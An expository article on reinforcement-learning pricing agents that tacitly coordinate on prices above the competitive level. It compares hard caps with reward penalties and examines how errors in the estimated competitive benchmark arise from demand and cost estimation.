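# Holding pricing agents to an estimated competitive price: caps, reward penalties and benchmark error

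## How pricing agents learn, and why their prices can settle too high

A pricing agent is software that chooses a firm's prices and learns from the profit they bring. Hotels and airlines have used pricing programs for decades, and online marketplaces spread them to much smaller sellers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a count by Chen, Mislove and Wilson, who found that by 2015 more than a third of the vendors of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing. Older programs followed rules written by people, while a learning agent finds its own way of pricing by trial and error. This worries economists and competition authorities because two such agents, each working only for its own firm's profit, may settle on prices well above competitive levels without any agreement between the firms or communication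 between the programs. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so it does little to address such cases.

One proposed remedy holds the agent to a benchmark, an estimate of the competitive price. A hard cap prevents the agent from choosing any price above the benchmark, while a reward penalty allows those prices but reduces the agent's reward for charging them. Both depend on an accurate estimate, because a benchmark set too low pushes down legitimate prices and one set too high lets agents keep charging more than the competitive price. The main open question about the remedy is how much harm these errors do and whether a cap or a penalty better limits that harm.

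### A market small enough to solve

Calvano and colleagues ran their agents in a simple simulated market, and most later work has kept it. Two firms sell similar products. Each customer buys from one of them or buys nothing, according to a formula that economists call logit demand:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a_1-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a_2-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of customers who buy from firm $i$, and $p_i$ is its price. The quality of each product, $a_i$, is 2, and the appeal of buying nothing, $a_0$, is 0. The parameter $\mu$, here 0.25, measures how different customers find the two products. When it is low, a small price difference moves many customers. Marginal cost $c$, the cost of supplying one more unit, is 1. Each firm's profit in a period is $(p_i-c)\,q_i$.

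Two prices matter in this market. The Nash price is the price at which no firm gains by changing its own price, if the market meets only once. To find it, take one firm's profit and ask what a small price rise does. The firm earns a little more on each of its $q_i$ sales, but it loses sales at the rate $q_i(1-q_i)/\mu$, and each lost sale costs it the margin $p_i-c$. At the best price the two effects cancel:

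$$q_i-(p_i-c)\,\frac{q_i(1-q_i)}{\mu}=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_i-c=\frac{\mu}{1-q_i}$$

When both firms charge 1.473, each sells 0.471 units. The right-hand side is then 0.25/0.529, or 0.473, which equals the margin, so 1.473 is the Nash price.

The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit. The calculation changes in one respect: some of the customers whom firm 1 drives away go to firm 2, and a cartel still earns the margin on them. This adds a term $(p_j-c)\,q_iq_j/\mu$ to the condition. With both firms at the same price $p$ and the same sales $q$, it becomes

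$$p-c=\frac{\mu}{1-2q}$$

At a price of 1.925, each firm sells 0.365 units and earns a margin of 0.25/0.270, or about 0.925. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) analyzes the same market and reports a profit per firm of 0.2229 at the competitive price of 1.4729 and 0.3375 at the cartel price of 1.9250. A perfect cartel would therefore earn each firm 51% more than competition would.

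The Nash price is 47% above marginal cost. Even firms that compete as hard as they can earn a margin in this market, because some customers prefer one product to the other. The competitive price therefore differs from marginal cost, which suggests more than one possible benchmark.

A price above the Nash price is supracompetitive, whatever caused it. To say how far above, researchers use a collusion index, which places the average price $\bar p$ between the Nash price $p^N$ and the monopoly price $p^M$:

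$$\text{collusion index}=\frac{\bar p-p^N}{p^M-p^N}$$

It is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. Some studies put profits in place of prices, and Calvano and colleagues call that version the profit gain. The two versions can differ a good deal, as the formulas above show when both firms charge the same steady price:

| Price of both firms | Units sold per firm | Profit per firm | Collusion index (prices) | Profit gain |
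|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0.471 | 0.2229 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.600 | 0.454 | 0.2725 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 1.700 | 0.435 | 0.3042 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.800 | 0.408 | 0.3266 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 1.925 | 0.365 | 0.3375 | 1 | 1 |

Firms that raise their prices halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price collect 71% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring. A profit gain of 85% therefore overstates how close prices are to the monopoly level. For a remedy that acts on prices, the better measure is how far prices have moved toward that level.

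### How the agent learns

In each period, the agent in these experiments observes the prices that both firms charged in the previous period, chooses its own price, and then observes the resulting profit. It is not given the demand formula. It chooses from a grid of 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.428, slightly below the Nash price, to 1.970, slightly above the monopoly price. The steps are 0.039 wide, and neither the Nash price nor the monopoly price lies exactly on the grid.

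The learning method is Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one number for every combination of situation and price. A situation, or state, is a pair of last period's prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 of them, and with 15 possible prices in each the table has 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, present and future, that follows from charging that price in that state. After each period the agent revises a single cell:

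$$Q(s,p)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\,\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $p$ is the price the agent charged in it, and $\pi$ is the resulting profit, which is the agent's reward. The new state $s'$ consists of the prices the two firms just charged. The maximum is the highest number in the table for $s'$, over all prices $p'$ the agent could charge next. The discount factor $\delta$, here 0.95, sets how much a unit of profit next period counts relative to a unit today. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the old estimate.

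The agent learns only through updates like the following. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.15, the cell holds 6.00, the period's profit is 0.322 and the highest number for the new state is 6.20. The new estimate is 0.322 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.21, so the cell moves from 6.00 to 6.03.

An agent that always charged the price with the highest number in its table would never find out about the others. So it sometimes picks a price at random, with probability $e^{-\beta t}$ in period $t$. At the value of $\beta$ that Calvano and colleagues use for most of their analysis, 0.000004, the agent still picks at random about one time in seven after 500,000 periods. Random picks eventually become rare, and the agent then almost always charges the price with the highest number.

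This procedure is guaranteed, under known conditions, to find the best policy for a single agent in a stable environment. The guarantee does not hold for two agents, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. Researchers can only find out what a pair will learn by running it.

### The experiment behind the concern

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 sessions for each. They let each session run until the highest-ranked price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 periods, which happened in nearly all sessions. The average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90% across the combinations. In the setting they study most closely it was 85%, which in the example market corresponds to a steady price of about 1.77 and a collusion index of about 0.65. The profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

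High prices alone did not show much, because agents that had failed to learn could also charge too much, and a firm would soon replace such software. The next question was why neither agent undercut the other, since doing so would raise its profit in the short term. If both firms charge 1.775, each earns 0.322. A firm that drops its price to about 1.60 earns 0.353 in that period, while its rival's profit falls to 0.228.

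Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to make this kind of cut for one period, then let both agents carry on. The rival lowered its price in response, and over the next five to seven periods both prices climbed back to where they had been. Including the profit lost in the price war, the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. They interpret this as a scheme of reward and punishment, which is what economists usually mean by collusion. Two other results fit this interpretation. When the agents were made short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16%. Agents with no record of past prices, which therefore could not respond to a cut, priced close to the Nash level.

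They report two substantial caveats. In the middle of their range of settings, learning took about 850,000 periods on average, or 97 years at one price change an hour. The coordination also depended on the particular pair of agents. When trained agents were matched with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, though it rose again as the agents kept learning.

### Does punishment hold the prices up?

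Den Boer and colleagues objected to the inference. They simplified the market to two possible prices so that they could examine the agents' strategies one by one, and showed that strategies without punishment can produce the same drop and recovery after a forced price cut. Many of the high prices in their simulations did not rest on collusive strategies. They concluded that this type of agent gave no immediate reason for alarm, but accepted that someone could probably build an agent that did.

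Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, addresses how slowly pricing agents learn. He replaces the table with two neural networks, one that estimates how profitable each price is and one that chooses the price, a method called soft actor-critic. The agent can now apply what it learns about one price to nearby prices, and it can charge any price in the range. After 50,000 periods, which is still nearly six years of hourly prices, the average profit gain over 100 runs was about 30%.

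Frick then repeated the test of a forced one-period price cut, once for each agent, and at 50,000 periods the cut was unprofitable in 36% of cases. His abstract gives this as 36% of simulations, but it is a share of individual agents' deviations. In the runs that passed the test, the rival cut its price for one period and then both agents raised their prices back up together, much as in the 2020 experiment.

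The 36% is weak evidence that the agents learned to threaten punishment. The share was 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level, and a firm near that level has almost nothing to gain from a price cut even if it goes unpunished. The profitable cuts are also weak evidence against a learned threat, since they typically brought gains of hundredths of a percent. Frick's agents also overcharge by much less than those of Calvano and colleagues. In the example market, a profit gain of 30% corresponds to a steady price of about 1.56, or a collusion index of about 0.19.

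Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, went back to Q-learning and trained 1,024 pairs of agents for two million periods each. The high prices reappeared, with an average price-based collusion index of 0.668. The pattern after a forced price cut also reappeared, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then switched learning off and examined what the agents had learned.

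Much of this behaviour does not look like a threat. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival responded with the same price war when an agent was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 914 pairs, every possible starting point led back to the same prices, so prices were bound to return after a cut or any other disturbance. When matched with a scripted rival that cooperates until someone undercuts it and then charges the Nash price forever, 77% of the trained agents undercut it within four periods and so lost a high price they could have kept.

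Cutting the price for one period and then returning to the old strategy is unprofitable, but a firm can deviate in other ways. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan against each agent's fixed strategy, and it raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. They argue that prices stay high because neither agent tries the profitable deviations once random exploration has died out.

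This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, where about half of the sessions in the main setting ended with each agent playing a best response to the other, and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the older figure covers only single-step improvements. But Calvano and colleagues describe their calculation as a comparison with the best response to the rival's final strategy, so this explanation depends on how one reads their method. Training may account for part of the gap. Five pairs trained to the original stopping rule had a smaller loss from imperfect play, 10.4%, but five pairs are too few to settle the question. The results for Q-learning also don't necessarily apply to agents like Frick's. In the run he shows in detail, small deviations led back to the high price, while larger ones led to a price near the Nash level that then persisted,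 which looks more like a threat.

The dispute matters a great deal for some purposes. A court looking for something like an agreement will care whether one agent's restraint depends on the other's retaliation. A regulator hoping to break up coordination by reshuffling or retraining the agents will care that the coordination depends on which agents are paired. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 when they paired agents from different runs with learning turned off.

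A benchmark depends much less on why prices are high, because it acts on the price level. If two agents charge 1.775 in a market whose Nash price is 1.473, customers pay 0.302 more per unit than they would at the Nash price, whether the agents punish each other or have stopped experimenting. Neither side of the dispute denies that prices in this market end up too high, although the amount varies with the set-up. With a grid of 200 prices and the same amount of training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's average index was only 0.23. However, a firm whose marginal cost has risen may also charge more than the benchmark, and a rule based only on the price level will treat it the same way as a colluding firm.

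### Where a benchmark can be attached

The learning formula leaves two places for a benchmark $b$: the set of prices that the agent may choose, and the reward.

A hard cap restricts the agent to grid prices at or below the benchmark, $p\le b$, both when it chooses a price and when it takes the maximum in the update. With the benchmark at the true Nash price of 1.473, only two of the 15 prices remain, 1.428 and 1.466. With a benchmark of 1.60, five remain, the highest being 1.583.

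A reward penalty keeps the whole grid and changes $\pi$. The amount by which a price exceeds the benchmark is the overcharge, and the penalty takes away a share $\lambda$ of it, the penalty rate, on every unit sold:

$$\pi=(p-c)\,q-\lambda\,\max(p-b,\,0)\,q$$

The agent learns from this reduced reward in the same way it learned from profit. Simulations are needed to find out whether its prices end up lower, because the formula changes only the reward at each price, and the agent still has to learn which price to charge.

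In a simulation, the researcher chooses the demand and the cost and so can set $b$ to the exact Nash price, but a regulator has to estimate demand and cost. The benchmark error is the estimated benchmark minus the true competitive price. At a penalty rate of 0.5 and a correct benchmark of 1.473, an agent that charges 1.775 loses 0.151 of its margin of 0.775 on each unit. If the benchmark is estimated at 1.60 instead, the agent loses only 0.088, and any price up to 1.60 incurs no penalty.

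## Which price to use as the benchmark

A regulator has to decide which price counts as competitive before it can measure benchmark error. The main candidates are marginal cost, the Nash price, the firm's own past prices and the average price of its rivals. Calculating them requires very different amounts of information, and the results differ even when that information is perfect.

The table below applies all four to the example market. In the first column of prices, the two firms compete. In the second, both have charged 1.775 for a long time. In the third, the firms compete after marginal cost rises from 1 to 1.2, which raises the Nash price to 1.650. In the last, a third seller enters. Garra (2026) calculated the Nash price for that case in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*.

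| | What a regulator must know | Firms compete | Firms collude | Cost rises | Third seller enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price charged | | 1.473 | 1.775 | 1.650 | 1.389 |
| Marginal cost | The firm's cost | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.200 | 1.000 |
| Nash price | All firms' costs, demand, who is selling | 1.473 | 1.473 | 1.650 | 1.389 |
| Own past price | The firm's price history | 1.473 | 1.775 | 1.473 | 1.473 |
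| Rivals' average | Current prices | 1.473 | 1.775 | 1.650 | 1.431 |

A good benchmark equals the price firms charge when they compete and is lower than the price they charge when they collude. Of the four benchmarks, only the Nash price meets both conditions here, and that is partly true by definition. It is also by far the hardest of the four to determine.

### Marginal cost

A regulator that uses marginal cost as the benchmark needs to know what one more unit costs the firm, but nothing about customers or rivals. Marginal cost is exactly the right benchmark in the textbook case where two firms sell identical products and every customer buys the cheaper one. This is the simplest of the market models compared in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025). Each firm gains by slightly undercutting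 the other until both charge marginal cost, so the Nash price equals marginal cost. Under logit demand, as in the example market, the Nash price stays above marginal cost.

In that kind of market, a price equal to marginal cost leaves nothing to pay for fixed costs, such as designing the product or renting a building. Each firm in the example market earns 0.2229 per period at the Nash price and zero at a price of 1. A firm with any fixed cost would lose money at that benchmark and eventually leave.

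Scarce capacity is a separate problem. At a price of 1, 99% of customers in the example market want to buy. If the two firms together can serve only 88%, some customers go without, and they may be the ones who wanted the product most. A higher price would reduce demand to match capacity, without collusion.

Deng and colleagues note that prices can rise above marginal cost when firms reach full capacity, but in their capacity-limited model the Nash price still equals marginal cost. They assume that each firm can serve more than half of the largest possible demand, and that the higher-priced firm sells nothing even if the lower-priced one has sold out. These assumptions keep the Nash price well defined, but they also rule out the case in which a marginal-cost benchmark would fail.

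### The Nash price

If the benchmark is the Nash price, only the part of a firm's margin that depends on its rivals' restraint counts as an overcharge, and the firm may keep the rest. That overcharge is close to what a regulator worried about collusion wants to remove. But calculating the Nash price requires estimates of every firm's cost, how customers choose between the products, and how many of them would rather buy nothing.

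The Nash price also depends on how many sellers there are and how they behave. With one seller, the formula gives 1.80, which is that seller's monopoly price. With two it gives 1.473, and with three it gives 1.370. Garra's third seller draws a random price between 1.428 and 1.518 each period instead of trying to maximise profit, and the Nash price for the other two firms is then 1.389.

The monopoly price for the original two firms falls even more, from 1.925 to 1.5625, because customers can now leave for the third seller. A regulator who kept 1.473 as the benchmark after the entry would be 0.084 too high, which is almost half the gap between the new competitive and monopoly prices (a collusion index of 0.48). If the third seller later left and the regulator kept 1.389, the benchmark would be 0.084 too low, and two firms competing normally would appear to overcharge.

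The Nash price is also defined as if firms set prices only once. When they do so repeatedly, high prices can be a Nash equilibrium too. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) discusses an example in which one seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution, whatever the other does, while the other learns the best response. Neither can gain by changing strategy, and both earn a constant fraction of monopoly revenue, though they would earn almost nothing in the one-shot equilibrium. The paper concludes that the outcome is non-competitive but not collusion, because the second seller is competing.

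*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) treats the choice of learning settings as a game between the designers of Q-learning agents. In equilibrium, when each designer's settings are the best reply to the other's, profits are slightly above the competitive level. A regulator who used such an equilibrium as the benchmark would therefore accept prices above the competitive level. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, defines competitiveness by the equilibrium of the one-shot game, as Calvano and colleagues do in effect. From here on, "true competitive price" means the price in that one-shot equilibrium.

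### Prices already in the market

Past prices and rivals' prices are attractive benchmarks mainly because a regulator can read them off a price list without estimating cost or demand.

A benchmark based on a firm's own past prices treats whatever it used to charge as legitimate. If two agents have charged 1.775 for a year, the benchmark is 1.775 and the measured overcharge is zero. The result therefore depends heavily on which period the regulator picks. In the simulations in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024), agents priced competitively early in training, then gradually raised their prices together. A benchmark taken from the early stage would have revealed the increase, but a running average of recent prices would have risen with it.

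But old prices also go out of date for reasons unrelated to collusion. After the cost increase in the table, a firm competing as hard as before would charge 1.650. Measured against its earlier price of 1.473, it would appear to overcharge by 0.18. At the old cost, a price of 1.650 would have meant a collusion index of 0.39.

The average price of rivals keeps up with costs as long as costs rise for everyone. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2024) uses a benchmark of this kind in a reward penalty. Its average includes the firm's own price, and the agent is penalized only for the part of its price above the average. Suppose two firms both charge the cartel price of 1.925. The average is also 1.925, so neither is penalized. If one firm cuts its price to 1.60, the average falls to about 1.76, and the firm that kept its price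 is penalized for being 0.16 above it. The penalty falls on whichever firm charges more, at any price level, and two firms that raise their prices in step never incur it. The penalty lowered profits in the paper's simulations, but the benchmark is not tied to a competitive price.

It also gives the wrong answer when the firms differ. If one product in the example market had a quality of 2.25 instead of 2, competing firms would charge 1.575 for it and 1.414 for its rival, a difference of 0.16 without any collusion.

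The Nash price is therefore the best of the four targets in principle. In some markets, though, it is hard to compute or misleading, even if the regulator knows cost and demand exactly.

### Goods with a fixed stock and a sell-by date

An empty airline seat is worth nothing after departure, and a plane has a fixed number of seats. Friedrich and colleagues model two airlines that sell seats on the same route over 20 periods. Demand follows the same logit formula as before, scaled to 1,000 customers per period. Each airline has 8,800 seats, an average of 440 per period. If one sells out, customers can only choose between the other airline and not flying.

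The condition that gave 1.473 no longer works here, because it assumes that a slightly lower price always brings in a few more customers. Once an airline has filled its seats, a lower price brings in nobody. Its profit has a kink at the price where the seats run out, and there is no closed formula for the equilibrium. Friedrich and colleagues compute it instead:

1. They treat the whole sales period as a single move. Each airline chooses all 20 prices before the first seat goes on sale, and its planned sales may not exceed its seats.
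2. Starting from a guess, a solver looks for the most profitable list of prices for one airline while the other airline's list stays fixed.
3. The solver then does the same for the other airline, against the new list, and keeps alternating until the lists stop changing.
4. The solver can get stuck on a list that is better than similar lists but not the best overall, so they start it from several different guesses.

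They also offer a proof that the resulting prices remain a Nash equilibrium when the airlines can react to each other during the sale.

Without a stock limit, this method gives a competitive price of 1.471, almost the same as the formula's. With a limit of 440 seats per period, it gives 1.693. At 1.471 each airline would have about 471 customers for its 440 seats, so it can charge more and still fill the plane, and neither gains by undercutting the other. The competitive price rises further with fewer seats, and at 365 per period, the number a cartel would sell, it equals the monopoly price of 1.925. The airlines then gain nothing by colluding, so 1.925 is a legitimate price, though it would be a clear sign of a cartel in a market without a stock limit.

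A regulator who applied the ordinary Nash price to the flight with 440 seats per period would set the benchmark about 0.22 too low. The computed price of 1.693 may also be about 0.02 too high, perhaps because the solver stopped before reaching the exact answer. By the demand formula, each airline sells about 436 seats per period at that price and 440 at 1.675. This error is small, but it arises in a simulation where the researchers know everything about the market.

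The right benchmark can also change as departure approaches. If the airlines value early income more than late income, equilibrium prices start lower and end higher. The model has the same customers in every period, but Friedrich and colleagues point out that real customers who book late tend to care less about price. A single benchmark for the whole sales period would then be too high for some days and too low for others.

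### Markets with two sides

Some platforms serve two groups of users and charge each group its own price. Chica and colleagues model two such platforms, which serve buyers and sellers at zero marginal cost. What users gain from joining depends on who else has joined. Buyers and sellers may each attract or repel users on their own side and on the other side.

Collusion usually raises both prices. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Competition and Collusion in Two-Sided Markets with an Outside Option*, prove that it does when the effects between the two sides are small. With larger effects, one of the prices can fall, and their simulation paper gives an example. In it, sellers gain $\phi$ from each unit of buyers on the platform, and buyers lose $\phi$ from each unit of sellers. Buyers also benefit from other buyers, while sellers harm each other. A website that shows advertisements fits this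 pattern fairly well, with advertisers as the sellers and readers as the buyers.

When $\phi$ is above roughly 0.5, the competitive price for sellers is higher than the collusive price. Chica and colleagues show this in a graph. Solving their equations for $\phi=2$ gives approximately these prices:

| | Price to buyers | Price to sellers | Share of buyers who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms compete | −0.07 | 2.12 | 95% |
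| Platforms collude | 0.90 | 1.89 | 69% |

Sellers pay to reach buyers, so competing platforms cut the buyers' price to slightly below zero, paying buyers a little to join. Nearly all buyers join, which makes access to them valuable to sellers, so the sellers' price is high. When the platforms collude, they stop competing for buyers and charge them 0.90. Many buyers then stay away, access to the rest is worth less, and the sellers' price falls.

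The overcharge of 0.97 is entirely on the buyers' side, so a hard cap on the sellers' price at its correct competitive level of 2.12 would not affect the colluding platforms. A collusion index computed from the sellers' price alone would be reversed, with a lower price indicating more collusion. Marginal cost would be an even worse benchmark, because it would set the cap at zero and forbid the competitive price. A regulator would need to calculate the competitive prices for both sides together and consider both.

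Chica and colleagues call this reversal uncommon, and they picked the numbers to demonstrate it. It also appears in earlier work they cite by Dewenter and colleagues, where newspaper readers can pay less under collusion than under competition if competition for advertising is strong and the newspaper market is large. Ride-hailing seems to follow the more familiar pattern. In a model by Cohen and Zhang, which Chica and colleagues also cite, collusion makes riders pay more and drivers earn less. According to the 2025 paper, updating a benchmark is also harder in a two-sided market, because a new platform can raise the Nash price, whereas a new seller in an ordinary market like Garra's lowers it.

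## Estimating the benchmark from demand and cost data

Firms rarely publish their marginal cost, so an economist who wants to compute a Nash price for a real market usually infers that cost from the prices they charge. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate demand from past prices and sales.
2. Assume a form of conduct, which means how the firms in fact compete, for example as Nash competitors or as a cartel.
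3. Work out the marginal cost at which firms behaving in that way would have chosen the observed prices.
4. Combine this cost with the demand estimate and solve for the Nash price.

Genesove and Mullin (1998), in *Testing static oligopoly models*, note that early studies used such inferred costs to fill gaps in cost data, while later ones often used them instead of cost data. This substitution works well enough where everyone agrees that the firms compete, but it works badly as a test for collusion because the result depends on the analyst's assumption in step 2.

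### Separating demand from price

In the example market, the demand formula can be turned into a straight line. Divide a firm's share of customers by $q_0$, the share who buy nothing, and take logarithms:

$$\ln\frac{q_i}{q_0}=\frac{a_i-a_0-p_i}{\mu}$$

When $\mu$ is 0.25, the line has a slope of −4. An analyst who plots the left-hand side against price should be able to find $\mu$ from the slope.

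But firms don't change their prices at random. Suppose the quality of product 1 rises from 2 to 2.25. Competing firms then charge 1.575 for it instead of 1.473, and its share of customers still grows from 47% to 57%. An analyst who sees the prices and sales but misses the improvement would measure a slope of about +5.8 and conclude that customers prefer to pay more. Real data mix many kinds of change, so the result is rarely that extreme, but the bias usually still makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

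The usual solution is an instrument, a variable that changes the price but has no other effect on how much customers want to buy. Changes in cost often qualify. When marginal cost in the example market rises from 1 to 1.2, the Nash price rises from 1.473 to 1.650 and the share of customers who buy nothing grows from 5.7% to 11.0%. Between those two points, the log ratio of buyers to non-buyers has a slope of −4 with respect to price, so the analyst recovers the correct $\mu$.

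Finding a good instrument takes knowledge of the industry. Genesove and Mullin studied sugar refining on the American East Coast from 1890 to 1914, when one company at times held up to 95% of refining capacity. The price of raw sugar was the refiners' main cost, but it was a poor instrument because the United States consumed a quarter of the world's sugar, so a jump in American demand could raise the raw price. Genesove and Mullin instead used imports of raw sugar from Cuba. Those imports varied with harvests, weather, a revolution and a war, and nearly all Cuban sugar went to the United States regardless of demand there. Cuban planters also could not wait for a better price, since cane lost sugar when cut late and raw sugar spoiled in the heat.

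Genesove and Mullin used quarterly data, although weekly prices were available. Grocers who need time to switch suppliers hardly respond to a price change within a week, so weekly data would have made demand look less sensitive to price than it was.

The last choice was the shape of the demand curve. They tried four common shapes. Statistical tests did not show which fitted best, but the four imply very different monopoly prices. In the summer quarter, at average cost, the monopoly price would be $5.90 per hundred pounds with a straight-line demand curve and about $39 with a log-linear one. The refiners charged $4.14 on average. Sales at prices around $4 give little information about how much customers would buy at $6, let alone $39.

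An analyst who wants a competitive benchmark faces the same problem in the other direction. If two agents have charged about 1.775 for years, the data contain no recent sales near 1.473, so the estimate of demand at that price depends on the shape of the demand curve the analyst chose.

### How a cartel price becomes a competitive benchmark

Suppose that the analyst has estimated demand perfectly. If the firms are Nash competitors, each one's margin is $\mu/(1-q)$, as the opening section derived, so the analyst can solve for cost:

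$$c=p-\frac{\mu}{1-q}$$

At a price of 1.473 this gives the correct cost of 1. Suppose the two firms then form a perfect cartel and charge 1.925, selling 0.365 each. The analyst, still assuming Nash conduct, calculates a margin of 0.25/0.635, or 0.394, and infers a marginal cost of 1.531. Firms with that marginal cost would charge 1.925 in the Nash equilibrium, so the estimated overcharge is zero, when the true figure is 0.452.

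If the analyst uses the Nash condition to infer cost from the firm's current price, then uses the same condition to compute a benchmark price from that cost, the benchmark will equal the current price, whatever that price is. A better demand estimate would not help, because any error in demand cancels out in the second step.

A different assumption about conduct gives a different cost. Economists often describe conduct with a single number, the conduct parameter $\theta$. In the example market, it can stand for the weight that each firm gives to its rival's profit when it sets its own price:

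$$p-c=\frac{\mu}{1-(1+\theta)\,q}$$

A value of 0 gives the condition for Nash competitors, and 1 gives the condition for a cartel. The table shows what an analyst would infer from three observed prices. True marginal cost is 1 and the correct benchmark is 1.473 in all three cases.

| Observed price | Assumed conduct | Inferred cost | Benchmark | Benchmark error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | Nash | 1.000 | 1.473 | 0 |
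| 1.473 | Cartel | −2.89 | none | none |
| 1.775 | Nash | 1.347 | 1.775 | +0.302 |
| 1.775 | Cartel | 0.295 | 0.793 | −0.680 |
| 1.925 | Nash | 1.531 | 1.925 | +0.452 |
| 1.925 | Cartel | 1.000 | 1.473 | 0 |

The rows for 1.775 matter most because pricing agents tend to settle at intermediate prices. The true conduct parameter at that price is 0.63, so it is wrong to assume either competition or a perfect cartel. An estimate that assumes competition misses the whole overcharge, while one that assumes a perfect cartel puts the benchmark at 0.793. That is below marginal cost, so a firm held to it would lose money on every unit.

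An analyst can reject the cartel assumption at a price of 1.473 because it would imply a negative cost, which no product has. Rough knowledge of cost therefore helps a good deal. If the analyst knows only that marginal cost lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the benchmark must lie between 1.29 and 1.65. This range is wide, but it excludes both benchmarks the table gives for a price of 1.775.

Rosen (2005) developed a method for analysts who don't want to assume a single form of conduct. The analyst specifies a set of possibilities, and conduct may vary within that set from one observation to the next. In the example, if the analyst sees a price of 1.775 and allows everything from Nash competition to a perfect cartel, marginal cost could be anywhere from 0.30 to 1.35 and the benchmark anywhere from 0.79 to 1.775. A single price can't narrow these ranges further, and they are too wide for a regulator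 to base a cap on.

### Inferring conduct from changes in demand

A single price isn't enough to infer both cost and conduct, but seeing how the price responds to a change in demand sometimes is. Suppose both firms charge 1.925 in each of two markets. In the first market they compete and have a marginal cost of 1.53, while in the second they form a cartel and have a marginal cost of 1. If the appeal of buying nothing, $a_0$, then rises from 0 to 0.5 in both markets, the competing firms cut their price to 1.83. The cartel cuts its price further, to 1.59, because much of its margin depended on customers lacking a good alternative.

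If an analyst still assumes Nash conduct when the price falls to 1.59, they must conclude that marginal cost fell from 1.53 to 1.24 when the alternative improved. Production did not change, so the assumption looks wrong. Under the cartel assumption, the inferred cost stays at 1. Economists test conduct by checking whether the inferred cost moves with something that should not affect it.

They can also estimate the conduct parameter $\theta$ directly from how prices respond to changes in demand. In the sugar study, demand became less sensitive to price every summer, when households and canneries needed sugar to preserve fruit. With linear demand, a monopolist facing constant costs would have raised its price by about $1.05 per hundred pounds each summer. After allowing for the cost of raw sugar, the actual price rose by 8 cents, which implies a $\theta$ of about 0.04.

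The weakness of this approach is that it infers the level of the margin from changes in the margin. Corts (1998), in *Conduct parameters and the measurement of market power*, argued that this inference can fail when firms collude over time. A cartel may choose its price according to what its members will stick to, and that price can respond to demand quite differently from the price in a one-shot model. The method will typically understate the market power of firms that collude at a price below the full monopoly level.

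Pricing agents could be an extreme case of this. The agents in Calvano and colleagues' experiments observe only past prices, so once exploration has died out, a shift in demand can affect their prices only through the slow revision of their tables. Suppose two of them stay at 1.925 after the alternative improves. The margin equation then fits both observations only if $\theta$ is −1, which would mean the firms compete harder than Nash competitors. The inferred marginal cost is 1.675 and the benchmark is 2.04, above even the monopoly price. An analyst would probably notice that a negative $\theta$ was wrong, but ruling out negative values would only bring back the assumption of Nash conduct and a benchmark of 1.925.

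*Measuring Competition with a Flexible Supply Model* (Fan and Sullivan, 2019) presents a model that includes the standard one-shot equilibrium but also allows for collusion. Fan and Sullivan designed it to be consistent with a range of economic theories, which they say conduct-parameter models are not. They show that, under their assumptions, an analyst can recover marginal cost without fixing the shape of the cost function, and they apply the method to airlines. This is a better starting point for a benchmark than assuming competition, but it still requires variation in the data that separates cost from conduct. Agents that rarely change their prices may not provide that variation.

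### Checks against measured costs

Researchers can check these methods only in industries where they can also measure marginal cost directly. Marginal cost was unusually easy to measure in sugar refining, because a refiner needed 107.5 pounds of raw sugar to make 100 pounds of refined sugar, and a trade journal published both prices every week. Genesove and Mullin took the remaining costs, such as fuel, wages and packaging, from refiners' testimony to official inquiries and from government audits. Their best estimate of these remaining costs was 26 cents per hundred pounds.

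They then set the cost data aside and inferred cost from prices, under several assumptions about conduct. At the average raw sugar price of $3.30, their estimates imply these marginal costs:

| Assumption about conduct | Marginal cost per 100 pounds | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None (cost measured directly) | $3.81 | |
| Conduct estimated from the data | $3.94 | +3% |
| Perfect competition (price equals marginal cost) | $4.02 | +6% |
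| Equal firms that each choose a quantity to sell | $3.62 | −5% |
| One dominant firm and many small ones | $2.91 | −23% |
| Monopoly | $1.75 | −54% |

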